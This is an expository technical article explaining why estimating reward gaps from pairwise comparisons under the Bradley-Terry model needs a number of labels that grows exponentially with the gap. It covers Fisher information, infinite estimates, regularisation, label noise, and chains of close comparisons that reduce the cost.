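# Why reward models learned from pairwise comparisons can have errors that grow exponentially with the size of the reward

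## Rewards, comparisons and the sigmoid curve

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and estimates how good people would judge the answer to be, as a single number called the reward. Companies use these rewards to train language models to give answers that people like. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to give calibrated scores, so the training data usually consist of pairs of answers, each labelled with the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to large neural networks. Raters compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. For language models, raters compare two written answers to the same prompt.

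A label of this kind records only which answer won, not by how much. Over many labels, the margin can be estimated from how often the weaker answer wins. Four wins in ten suggest that the two answers are close, and one in ten suggests a wider margin. When one answer is far better, the weaker one almost never wins, so the labels look the same whether the margin is large or enormous. Under the standard model of such choices, the number of labels needed to measure a margin grows exponentially with the margin.

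### The Bradley-Terry model

That standard model comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another is

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

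The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the reward gap, Δ, increases. Solving for Δ gives $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the win probability, so the gap is the logarithm of the odds of winning. Christiano and colleagues compare the gap to the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings, which predicts how often one beats the other.

Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. If someone adds 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt, the additions cancel and no win probability changes. Comparisons therefore identify rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, and a raw score of 7 means nothing on its own. Because the constant is arbitrary, OpenAI could shift the finished reward model for InstructGPT so that answers written by its labellers scored 0 on average, as *Training language models to follow instructions with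 human feedback* (2022) describes.

A few values of the curve show the problem with large gaps. The last column gives a constant, κ, defined below.

| Gap Δ (log-odds) | Win probability of the better answer | The weaker answer wins once in | κ if this is the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 21 | 22 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 149 | 150 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2,982 | 2,983 |
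| 10 | 99.995% | 22,027 | 22,028 |

The sigmoid curve flattens as the reward gap grows, which is called saturation. Increasing the gap from 0 to 3 raises the win probability by 45 percentage points, but increasing it from 5 to 8 raises it by only about 0.6 of a point.

Real raters probably do not follow the sigmoid curve when the gap in reward is large. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at a constant rate however large the gap. Under that assumption, the better answer has at most a 95 per cent chance of winning. This makes large gaps even harder to measure, because the rare wins by the worse answer that would indicate the size of the gap are hard to distinguish from random mistakes.

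### Fitting a reward model

Developers fit the reward model by minimising the logistic loss, which for each labelled pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{winner}}) - r(x, y_{\text{loser}})\big),$$

averaged over the dataset. The rewards that minimise it are the maximum likelihood estimate: the ones that make the observed choices most probable. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, which is all it is, except that a large neural network computes the rewards. The network matters for theory, though. Classical results treat a fixed set of players with one score each, whereas, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out, a reward model has to score every possible prompt and answer with a single network.

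How much each label changes the fitted gap depends on how surprising the label is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the weight as $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, where Δ is the model's current gap in favour of the winner, so the weight shrinks as the model becomes more confident in that winner. At a fitted gap of 5, a win by the expected winner has a weight of 0.0067 and an upset has a weight of 0.9933. One upset therefore lowers the gap as much as 148 expected wins raise it. The fit settles where these effects balance, so the estimate of a large gap depends almost entirely on a few upsets.

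If one answer wins every comparison with another, nothing in the data limits the fitted gap between their rewards. Datasets commonly hold only one comparison per prompt, and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) observes that the Bradley-Terry fit then sends the gap to infinity. In practice, fitted gaps stay finite because the answers share one network and developers penalize large weights or stop training early. The size of the gaps therefore depends on those choices as well as on the labels.

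In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that minimising the loss brings the model's win probabilities as close as possible to the true ones in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The data encode win probabilities, and inverting the sigmoid then converts these into reward gaps.

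### How the rewards reach the language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of putting a reward model to work. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. They then collect comparisons between its answers and fit a reward model. Finally they train the language model to produce answers with high reward, while a penalty keeps it close to where it started. In this last stage the language model is the policy, a rule that assigns each possible answer a probability, and the fine-tuned model from the first stage is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy π should maximise

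$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only around the kind of answer it saw in training. The number β sets its strength. This problem has an exact solution: the best policy takes each answer's probability under the reference policy, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For any two answers, then,

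$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \; e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses this solution to work out the reward from the policy. Any policy is the best one for some reward. That reward, for a given answer, is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can put the scaled log-ratio into the logistic loss and train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

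DPO still assumes the Bradley-Terry model, so it has the same problem with large gaps. If the fitted gap grows to infinity, the policy gives the losing answer zero probability, whatever the value of β. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports a related warning from Azar and colleagues that, without an explicit reward model, DPO loses a source of regularization and the policy may become deterministic.

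In offline training, developers collect all the comparisons beforehand, typically between answers from the reference policy. In online training, the policy generates new answers as it learns, and people label them and add them to the dataset. Christiano and colleagues already used online training, and found that it stopped the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Online training also gives the learner some control over which answers are compared, and so over which gaps it can measure, while an offline learner is limited to the gaps in its dataset.

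### What counts as a large reward

Reward is not observable and has no natural unit, so its size is measured relative to the noise in people's choices. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a more general one in which the win probability is $\sigma(\mu/s)$, where $\mu$ is the average difference in quality between two answers and $s$ is the scale of the noise. Doubling every reward changes this probability in the same way as halving the noise, so the two can't be distinguished from labels. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reaches the same conclusion from a model of raters with limited attention, in which labels determine only the product of the rater's attention and the true difference. If attention is uniform, it only rescales the reward. A large reward gap therefore means that people almost always agree with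 themselves and each other about which answer is better, regardless of how important they think the choice is.

From here on, Δ is in units of log-odds, and R is the largest gap between any two answers to the same prompt. Papers use different units, so the same exponential can have twice the exponent in one paper that it has in another. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, let rewards run from $-R_{\max}/2$ to $R_{\max}/2$, so their $R_{\max}$ is R. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a decision-making model in which the win probability is $\sigma(2\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward, so their differences have to be doubled to get Δ.

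It is uncertain how large R is in practice. The InstructGPT developers found that their training labellers agreed about 73 per cent of the time, and a second group about 77 per cent. If every pair had the same gap and labellers chose independently, those figures would correspond to gaps of roughly 1.6 and 1.9, which are harmless. But a mixture of near-ties and pairs with an obvious winner could produce the same averages, and R depends on the largest gaps. Chen and colleagues argue that one answer often strictly dominates another, for instance when a question has a single correct solution.

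The constant κ turns all this into a number that can enter a proof. It is the inverse of the sigmoid's smallest slope over the allowed gaps. The slope at a gap Δ is $\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, which is smallest at the edge, so

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{\sigma(R)\,(1-\sigma(R))} = 2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}.$$

(Some papers write κ for the slope itself.) Multiplying by κ converts an error in the win probability into an error in the gap. If a learner knows a win probability to within ε, and the true and estimated gaps both lie within R, then it knows the gap to within κε. In the table, κ is almost exactly the number of comparisons per upset at the largest gap.

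*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) carries out this conversion in its analysis, and the constant looks harmless there because the paper assumes rewards between 0 and 1. In log-odds units, this assumes that people prefer the best answer to the worst at most 73 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues make the same conversion without fixing the range, and the factor becomes on the order of $e^{R}$. This is the worst case, however. The factor is only about 4 for close pairs, so a proof that applies κ to every pair can make a problem look harder than it is.

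### Order, win probability and gap

Whether this matters depends on whether the goal is to learn only which of two answers is better, the probability that one beats the other, or the size of the gap between their rewards.

Learning which of two answers has the higher reward gets easier as the gap between their rewards grows. Xing shows that telling a small gap of Δ from one of −Δ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ labels, and at a gap of 5 a single label favours the better answer 99.3 per cent of the time. Pukdee and colleagues remark that a reward with large margins is easier to learn. This is consistent with exponential growth in the error, because they state their goal as predicting the winner of a new pair, which requires only the order. For DPO, *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes predicting the winner, which depends on the sign of the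 score difference, from the further task of approximating the log-odds.

Win probabilities are also no harder to estimate when the reward gap is large. With 2,500 labels on one pair, the standard error of the observed win rate is at most one percentage point for any gap. The error in the estimated size of the gap does grow exponentially, because at large gaps a tiny error in the probability becomes a large error in the log-odds.

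Without the KL penalty, perhaps only the order of the rewards matters, since *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that the best policy in that case always gives the answer with the highest reward. With the penalty, the size of the rewards also matters, through the factor $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers, the reference policy gives the better one with a probability of one in a million, and β is 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation. If the reward gap Δ is 5, the best policy gives the better answer about 2 per cent of the time, and raters would pick that answer in 99.33 per cent of comparisons. If the gap is 8, the figures are about 90 per cent and 99.97 per cent. The example is deliberately extreme, and mistaking one gap for the other would hardly matter for answers that the reference policy already produces often.

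The gap can also matter when a learner only needs to rank two answers, if it never compares them directly. For example, suppose two good answers have rewards 5 and 8 points higher than the same weak answer. Both beat the weak answer almost every time, so to learn from those comparisons which is better, the learner has to distinguish a win rate of 99.33 per cent from one of 99.97 per cent. In a direct comparison, the gap would be 3 and the better answer would win about 95 per cent of the time.

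## How many labels one pair of answers needs as the gap grows

The simplest case has one prompt, two answers and $n$ raters, each of whom independently picks the answer they think is better. Reward-model datasets seldom have more than one label per pair, but this case isolates the effect of a large gap from the effects of a neural network and other answers. The task is to estimate the gap Δ from the $n$ labels.

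### The information in one label

Let $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ be the chance that the better answer wins, and let $y$ be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of one label is $y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$. Because the sigmoid has slope $p(1-p)$, the derivative of this expression with respect to Δ simplifies to $y - p$, which is the label's pull on the fitted gap. At the true gap these pulls average zero, and their variance is the Fisher information:

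$$I(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2\big] = p(1-p).$$

The information from independent labels adds up. In large samples, the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate approaches the inverse of the total:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) \approx \frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)} = \frac{2 + e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta}}{n}.$$

The numerator is the constant κ when the largest gap is Δ. Sawarni and colleagues derive the matrix version of this formula for rewards that are linear in a set of features, and the variance also grows exponentially with the size of the reward in that case.

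The table gives the number of labels needed to reduce the standard error to 0.5, which means knowing the odds to within a factor of about 1.6.

| Gap Δ | Win probability | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 | Upsets expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 20 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 38 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 602 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 88,000 | 4.0 |

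The last column explains the others, because at large gaps the estimate is roughly the logarithm of the number of labels per upset, and its accuracy depends on how many upsets there are. If a developer expects four upsets, the actual count typically varies by about two, or half the total, which shifts the estimate by about 0.5. Four upsets give about this accuracy at any large gap, but at a gap of 10 it takes about 88,000 labels to get them. A developer who doesn't know the gap in advance could keep collecting labels until four upsets have occurred, which takes $4(1+e^{\Delta})$ labels on average, almost the same number.

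Letting the allowed error grow with the gap helps only a little. If the developer wants a standard error of 10 per cent of the gap instead of a fixed 0.5, that takes about 510 labels at a gap of 1, 240 at a gap of 2, 600 at a gap of 5 and 22,000 at a gap of 10. Small gaps need many labels because 10 per cent of a small gap is a small error. Beyond a gap of about 2.4, the number of labels rises with the gap because the exponential growth outweighs the larger allowed error.

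The variance formula only holds when there are enough labels to expect several upsets. With 100 labels at a gap of 10, it gives a standard error of about 15, but this does not describe the actual spread of the estimates, because 99.5 per cent of such datasets contain no upsets.

### Why a better estimator cannot avoid the exponential

Another estimator might use the labels better than maximum likelihood does. The Cramér–Rao bound implies that no unbiased estimator can have a variance below the inverse of the total Fisher information. But useful estimators are often biased, and the bound doesn't rule out a biased estimator that does much better. Comparing two possible values of the gap shows whether any estimator could.

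Suppose that the gap is either Δ or Δ+1, and Δ is large. The chance of an upset is then about $e^{-\Delta}$ in one case and $e^{-\Delta-1}$ in the other. The KL divergence measures how much evidence an average label provides for the true value over the alternative. If the true gap is Δ, each upset adds one unit of evidence for it, and upsets happen with probability $e^{-\Delta}$. Each expected win is slightly more likely under the larger gap, which takes away $e^{-\Delta} - e^{-\Delta-1}$ on average. The difference is

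$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\Delta} \,\|\, P_{\Delta+1}\big) \approx e^{-\Delta} - \big(e^{-\Delta} - e^{-\Delta-1}\big) = e^{-\Delta-1} \approx 0.37\,e^{-\Delta}.$$

By an inequality due to Bretagnolle and Huber, any rule for choosing between the two gaps after $n$ labels has error probabilities that sum to at least $\tfrac12 e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Now take any estimator that comes within half a point of the true gap at least 90 per cent of the time, whichever of the two gaps is true. Choosing the gap nearer to its estimate gives a rule with error probabilities that sum to at most 0.2. Putting these together,

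$$\tfrac12 \exp\!\big(-0.37\,n\,e^{-\Delta}\big) \le 0.2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge 2.5\,e^{\Delta}.$$

This is about 370 labels at a gap of 5 and 55,000 at a gap of 10. The variance formula implies that maximum likelihood needs about $11\,e^{\Delta}$ labels to reach the same target. A better method could therefore reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of about four, and the number would still grow exponentially with the gap.

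The argument applies to any estimator that uses only these labels, including neural networks and Bayesian methods, as long as the estimator has to work for both gaps. A program that always prints "10" is perfectly accurate when the gap is 10, but its accuracy does not come from the labels. Other information, such as comparisons with answers of intermediate quality, can also help.

If the gap has no limit, the worst case is worse than exponential. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that every estimator then has an infinite worst-case expected error, for any number of labels n. Their proof uses the fact that the better item wins all n comparisons with probability at least $1/2^n$, however close the items are. When this happens, the data fit the true scores multiplied by 2, by 100 or by a million equally well, so the error has no upper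 limit. This is why theorems about reward estimation assume a largest gap R. That assumption also limits the error, because an estimate restricted to the allowed range can't be wrong by more than the width of that range. The number of labels a learner needs to do appreciably better than a guess then grows exponentially with R.

### Unanimous labels and infinite estimates

At a gap of 5, there is a 51 per cent chance that 100 labels all favour the better answer, in which case the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite. Unanimous labels still provide a lower limit on the gap, but no upper one. If the gap were below 3.5, the chance of 100 unanimous labels would be less than 5 per cent, so a developer who sees them can be fairly confident that the gap is at least that large. The lower limit rises slowly as unanimous labels are added. Establishing with the same confidence that a gap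 is at least 10 would take about 66,000 labels, all favouring the better answer.

Infinite estimates are a weakness of maximum likelihood, and they can occur even when the true gap is small. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options, where the first has a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0. The dataset compares the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The first option wins that single comparison with probability 0.73, which makes the fitted gap between it and the third plus infinity. It loses with probability 0.27, which makes the fitted gap minus infinity. A policy trained to maximise the fitted reward would then always choose the third option, whose true reward is 0. The true gap is 1, and about 20 labels would have measured it reasonably well.

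Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957 worked out when the Bradley-Terry estimates are finite. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain Ford's condition using sports teams. The estimates are all finite if and only if you cannot divide the teams into two groups such that one group won every game between them. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives an equivalent condition. If you draw an arrow from each item to every item it has beaten, you must be able to follow the arrows from any item to any other. For a single pair, each answer must have won at least once, which takes at least two labels.

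Albert and Anderson extended the condition to logistic regression in 1984. Suppose that a reward model computes its scores as a weighted sum of features, and that some choice of weights ranks the winner above the loser in every labelled pair. Each doubling of those weights doubles every fitted gap and makes all the labels more likely, so the likelihood has no maximum at finite weights. Statisticians call this separation. The same happens with a neural network large enough to rank every training pair correctly, because multiplying the weights of its last layer scales all of its rewards.

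How likely the data are to satisfy Ford's condition depends on the largest gap, $R$. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) relates this probability to the Fisher information of the whole set of comparisons. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a simpler bound. With $m$ items and at least $L$ labels on every compared pair, the chance that at least one compared pair is unanimous is at most $m(m-1)\,\sigma(R)^L$. For ten items and a largest gap of 5, this bound falls below 5 per cent at about 1,120 labels per pair. The estimates can be finite with far fewer labels, because Ford's condition allows some pairs to be unanimous if upsets on other pairs complete the paths.

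Software does not always warn users that an estimate is infinite. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted the Bradley-Terry model to 262 basketball games from the start of the 2014–15 NBA season, when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of theirs. The standard routine in the statistics program R put the 76ers 19.24 below the San Antonio Spurs on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning. That estimate would mean odds of more than 200 million to one against the 76ers beating the Spurs. The true estimate is minus infinity, and the size of the reported number depends only on where the program stopped searching. Because the standard error was so large, a test absurdly found no apparent evidence of a difference between a team that had lost every game and one that had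 won 13 of 17.

### What regularisation does

Regularisation adds a penalty that makes extreme estimates less attractive, so that the answer is always finite. David Firth introduced a well-known version in 1993. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information to the log-likelihood. As a gap grows, the information shrinks towards zero and the penalty grows without limit. The log-likelihood can never rise above zero, so it cannot make up for this, and the best total always lies at a finite gap. For a single pair, the correction amounts to adding half a win to each side before computing the odds. If one answer has won all $n$ comparisons, the estimate is

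$$\hat\Delta = \log\frac{n + \tfrac12}{\tfrac12} = \log(2n+1).$$

With 100 unanimous labels this is 5.3, whether the true gap is 5, 10 or 50. Another common choice is to penalise the square of the gap, which is equivalent to assuming beforehand that the gap comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. The strength of the penalty determines the standard deviation of that distribution. Here are the results for the same 100 unanimous labels:

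| Method | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite |
| Firth's correction | 5.3 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 1 | 3.4 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 10 | 7.2 |

All the estimates fit the labels in that they make the first answer a strong favourite. But the labels do not determine whether the gap is 3.4 or 7.2. These gaps correspond to win probabilities of about 97 and 99.9 per cent, and their odds differ by a factor of nearly 50.

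Kosmidis and Firth prove that Firth's correction gives finite estimates for any logistic regression whose features are not redundant, and that it moves the fitted probabilities towards one half. They also point out that, with a fixed number of comparisons, the corrected estimate can take only finitely many values, so some true values are too large for any confidence interval to contain. For one pair and 100 labels, the highest possible estimate is 5.3, and the usual 95 per cent interval around it ends at about 8.1, so no interval contains a true gap of 10.

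Weight decay, the usual penalty in deep learning, acts on a network's weights, so it affects the gaps indirectly. Christiano and colleagues used this kind of penalty and adjusted its strength to keep the loss on held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The size of their fitted rewards therefore depended partly on this rule. This mattered less because they also rescaled the rewards to a constant standard deviation before training the policy. Rescaling removes errors in the overall size of the rewards, but not in the size of one gap relative to another.

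Stopping training early has a similar effect. If gradient descent adjusts a gap directly and the labels are unanimous, the gap grows at a rate proportional to $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, or about $e^{-\Delta}$. The gap therefore grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, so reaching 10 takes about 148 times as many steps as reaching 5. A fitted gap of 6 on such a pair may depend more on how long training ran than on the raters.

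Zhu and colleagues instead change the labels during training. After each pass through the data, their method moves every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction. Pairs with many labels still settle near the right gap. When a pair has only one label, that label moves towards the prediction before it can change the prediction much, so the pair has little influence. This prevents the failure in the three-option example, but the model learns almost nothing about the third option. The method is a sensible way to handle a single label, but it can't supply the upsets needed to measure a large gap.

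### Noise that does not follow the sigmoid

The exponential comes from the sigmoid's tails, where each extra point in the gap makes upsets about $e$ times rarer. Other models of choice have different tails. In general, if the win probability is $G(\Delta)$ and the slope of this curve is $g(\Delta)$, the information in one label is

$$I(\Delta) = \frac{g(\Delta)^2}{G(\Delta)\,\big(1-G(\Delta)\big)}.$$

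Kosmidis and Firth list this quantity for five common curves. It falls to zero for all of them as the gap grows, but at very different rates.

Louis Thurstone's 1927 model assumes that each judgement has normally distributed noise. Normal tails are very thin, so the number of labels grows roughly like $e^{t^2/2}/t$, where $t$ is the gap in standard deviations of the noise. The Cauchy distribution, at the other extreme, has such heavy tails that doubling a large gap only halves the chance of an upset. The slope of its curve falls like $1/\Delta^2$ and the upset probability like $1/\Delta$, so the information falls like $1/\Delta^3$ and the number of labels grows with the cube of the gap. The next table gives the number of labels needed for a standard error of 0.5, with all three curves scaled to have the same slope at a gap of zero.

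| Gap | Sigmoid (Bradley-Terry) | Normal noise (Thurstone) | Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 34 |
| 2 | 38 | 29 | 114 |
| 5 | 602 | 1,010 | 1,260 |
| 10 | 88,000 | 1.3 billion | 9,700 |

Heavy-tailed noise requires more labels at moderate gaps because it makes the labels noisier. But measuring a gap of 10 takes about a ninth as many labels with Cauchy noise as with the sigmoid, and with normal noise it takes too many to be practical. Shah and colleagues analyze the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models together using an assumption that both satisfy about the curvature of the choice curve (strong log-concavity). Cauchy noise violates this assumption once large gaps are allowed.

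So growth is not exponential for every kind of comparison. We cannot tell from the labels on one pair which curve is right, because they only let us estimate a win rate, and every curve can produce any win rate with a suitable gap. A win rate of 99.33 per cent means a gap of 5 under the sigmoid, about 3.9 under normal noise and roughly 60 under Cauchy noise.

The number of labels needed also depends on which quantity the developer wants to measure. The log-odds of winning, $\Delta$, depend only on the win probability, so measuring them takes $(2 + e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta})$ divided by the squared standard error labels, whatever the noise. Cauchy noise seems to need few labels because large reward gaps produce small log-odds. At a gap of 10, the weaker answer still wins 4 per cent of the time, and the log-odds are only 3.2. When R is in log-odds units, the exponential growth therefore comes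 from using binary labels. The assumption about noise matters when someone interprets log-odds as a difference in how good the answers are.

### When some labels are wrong

Raters also press the wrong button, misread an answer or lose concentration. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, model such mistakes by assuming that each label flips with a fixed probability ε. The chance that the recorded label favours the better answer is then

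$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

Christiano and colleagues assume that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time. This is the same model with ε = 5 per cent, because half of the random answers are right by chance.

If the developer knows ε, the information in one label about the true gap becomes

$$I_\varepsilon(\Delta) = \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

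Flipping 1 per cent of labels raises the number needed by 5 per cent at a gap of 1, by a factor of 2.6 at a gap of 5, and about 230-fold at a gap of 10, from 88,000 to 20 million. With Christiano and colleagues' rate, the increase at a gap of 10 is about 1,300-fold. At that gap, only one label in 22,027 is a genuine upset, but one in 100 is a mistake at the 1 per cent rate, so more than 99 per cent of apparent upsets are mistakes. To measure the gap, the developer has to detect a tiny excess over the expected number of mistakes. Once genuine upsets are rarer than mistakes, the number of labels needed grows like $\varepsilon\,e^{2\Delta}$, with twice the exponent it has when no labels are flipped.

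Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound in which flips seem to do much less harm, increasing the error of the learned policy by a factor of only $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 1.02 when ε is 1 per cent. This factor describes how much flips squeeze win probabilities towards one half, and so how much a correction has to stretch them back, which is a small effect at every gap. The 230-fold increase in the number of labels needed comes from random variation in the labels. Clean labels at a large gap have almost none, which partly makes up for the flatness of the sigmoid, but even rare flips add enough to remove that advantage. The bound misses this effect because it assumes the worst possible noise for each label.

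Ignoring the flips produces a different error, which more data cannot fix. The Bradley-Terry fit matches the recorded win rate, as Pukdee and colleagues' result on KL divergence implies, and with 1 per cent flips this rate never exceeds 99 per cent. The fitted gap therefore can't exceed $\log(0.99/0.01) \approx 4.6$ in the limit of many labels. A true gap of 5 is estimated as 4.1, and a true gap of 10 as 4.6.

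Correcting for flips requires an accurate value of ε, which the labels on one pair can't provide. Suppose that the true gap is 10, the true flip rate is 1 per cent, and there are enough labels to know the win rate exactly. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 0.9 per cent would calculate a gap of 6.8. One who assumes 1.1 per cent would find that the worse answer wins less often than flips alone would make it win, so no finite gap would fit. In practice the rate is often a guess or a tuning parameter. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) fits the rate of random answers to the data, and notes that Christiano and colleagues do not explain how they chose 10 per cent. Chowdhury and colleagues use cross-validation to choose the ε that works best on held-out data.

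The two corrections that Chowdhury and colleagues compare also behave differently when all labels on a pair agree. Conservative DPO, Eric Mitchell's method, treats every label as a mixture of the recorded preference, with weight 1−ε, and its reverse, with weight ε. With ε at 1 per cent, the best fit to a unanimous pair is a gap of 4.6, so the method regularises even when no label is wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues' own loss removes the bias that flips cause on average. It has no minimum on a unanimous pair, so the gap grows without limit, as in ordinary DPO.

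Mistakes are probably not equally likely on every pair, and newer methods try to identify which labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair, ignores the pair if this is one half, and can reverse the label if it is higher. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison its own reliability weight. They also show that the best possible test confuses flipped and correct labels with probability $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$, even when the true gap $\Delta$ is known, if the two kinds of label are equally likely beforehand. This is 27 per cent at a gap of 1 and 0.7 per cent at a gap of 5, so wrong labels are easiest to spot on the pairs with the largest gaps.

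When the gap between two answers is large, a genuine win for the weaker answer is most valuable but also looks most like a labelling mistake. If a program reverses every label that strongly contradicts the model, it removes the evidence that keeps large gaps finite. Luo and colleagues observe that reducing the weight of such labels makes the fitted gaps larger in the next round, so the program flags still more labels as suspect. They prevent this by dividing the gaps by a measure of their spread before deciding which labels to distrust. In their experiments with a language model, the win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10 to 30 per cent. However, their consistency theorem covers only the direction of the reward's weights, which determines the ranking of answers and the relative sizes of the gaps, but not the overall size of the rewards.

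## Direct comparisons and chains of close comparisons among many items

If a developer compares two answers only with each other, measuring a reward gap of 10 between them with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 88,000 labels. If other answers lie between the two in reward, the developer can compare neighbours and add up the small gaps, which takes about 900 labels for the same standard error.

### Adding up small gaps

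Suppose answer A has a reward 10 higher than answer E, and B, C and D lie between them at intervals of 2.5. The developer can collect $n$ labels. If all $n$ labels compare the same two answers, the estimate of the reward gap $g$ between them has variance $\kappa(g)/n$, where $\kappa(g) = 2 + e^{g} + e^{-g}$. Using every label to compare A with E therefore gives a variance of about $22{,}000/n$.

If the labels are instead split equally among the four neighbouring pairs, each pair gets $n/4$ labels, and the estimate of its gap has a variance of $4 \times 14.26/n$, or about $57/n$. The four estimates come from different labels, so their errors are independent and their variances add up to about $228/n$, roughly a hundredth of the variance of the direct comparison. The variance is lower because upsets are more common between neighbours. B beats A once in 13 comparisons, while E beats A once in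 22,027.

| Number of links | Gap of each link | Variance of the total gap, times n | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct) | 10 | 22,028 | 88,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 602 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 271 | 1,080 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 228 | 910 |
| 5 | 2 | 238 | 950 |
| 10 | 1 | 509 | 2,030 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 40,100 | 160,000 |

Very short links are inefficient because each one gets few labels and the errors of many estimates accumulate. A chain of a hundred links gives a worse estimate than comparing the two end items directly.

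To find the best link, let the total gap be $R$ and each link $g$. The chain has $R/g$ links, and each gets $ng/R$ labels, so the variance of the total is

$$\frac{R}{g} \cdot \frac{R}{g\,n}\,\kappa(g) = \frac{R^2}{n} \cdot \frac{\kappa(g)}{g^2}.$$

Setting the derivative of $\kappa(g)/g^2$ to zero gives $g \tanh(g/2) = 2$, so $g \approx 2.4$. At that gap the better answer wins about 92 per cent of the time. The ratio is then 2.28, so the variance is about $2.3R^2/n$.

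With a chain, the number of labels needed therefore grows with the square of $R$ instead of exponentially. Estimating a gap of 20 with a standard error of 0.5 would take about 1.9 billion labels by direct comparison and about 3,650 with a chain of eight links.

### What a chain requires

A chain requires intermediate answers whose rewards the developer knows roughly. The spacing doesn't have to be exactly even. If the four links have gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead of 2.5 each, an equal split of the labels gives a variance of 373/n, and giving more labels to the longer links reduces this to 309/n. One large gap increases the variance much more. With three links of 1 and one of 7, the variance is about 4,460/n with an equal split and 1,590/n with the best split. In general, the number of labels needed to reach a given variance grows exponentially with the length of the longest link.

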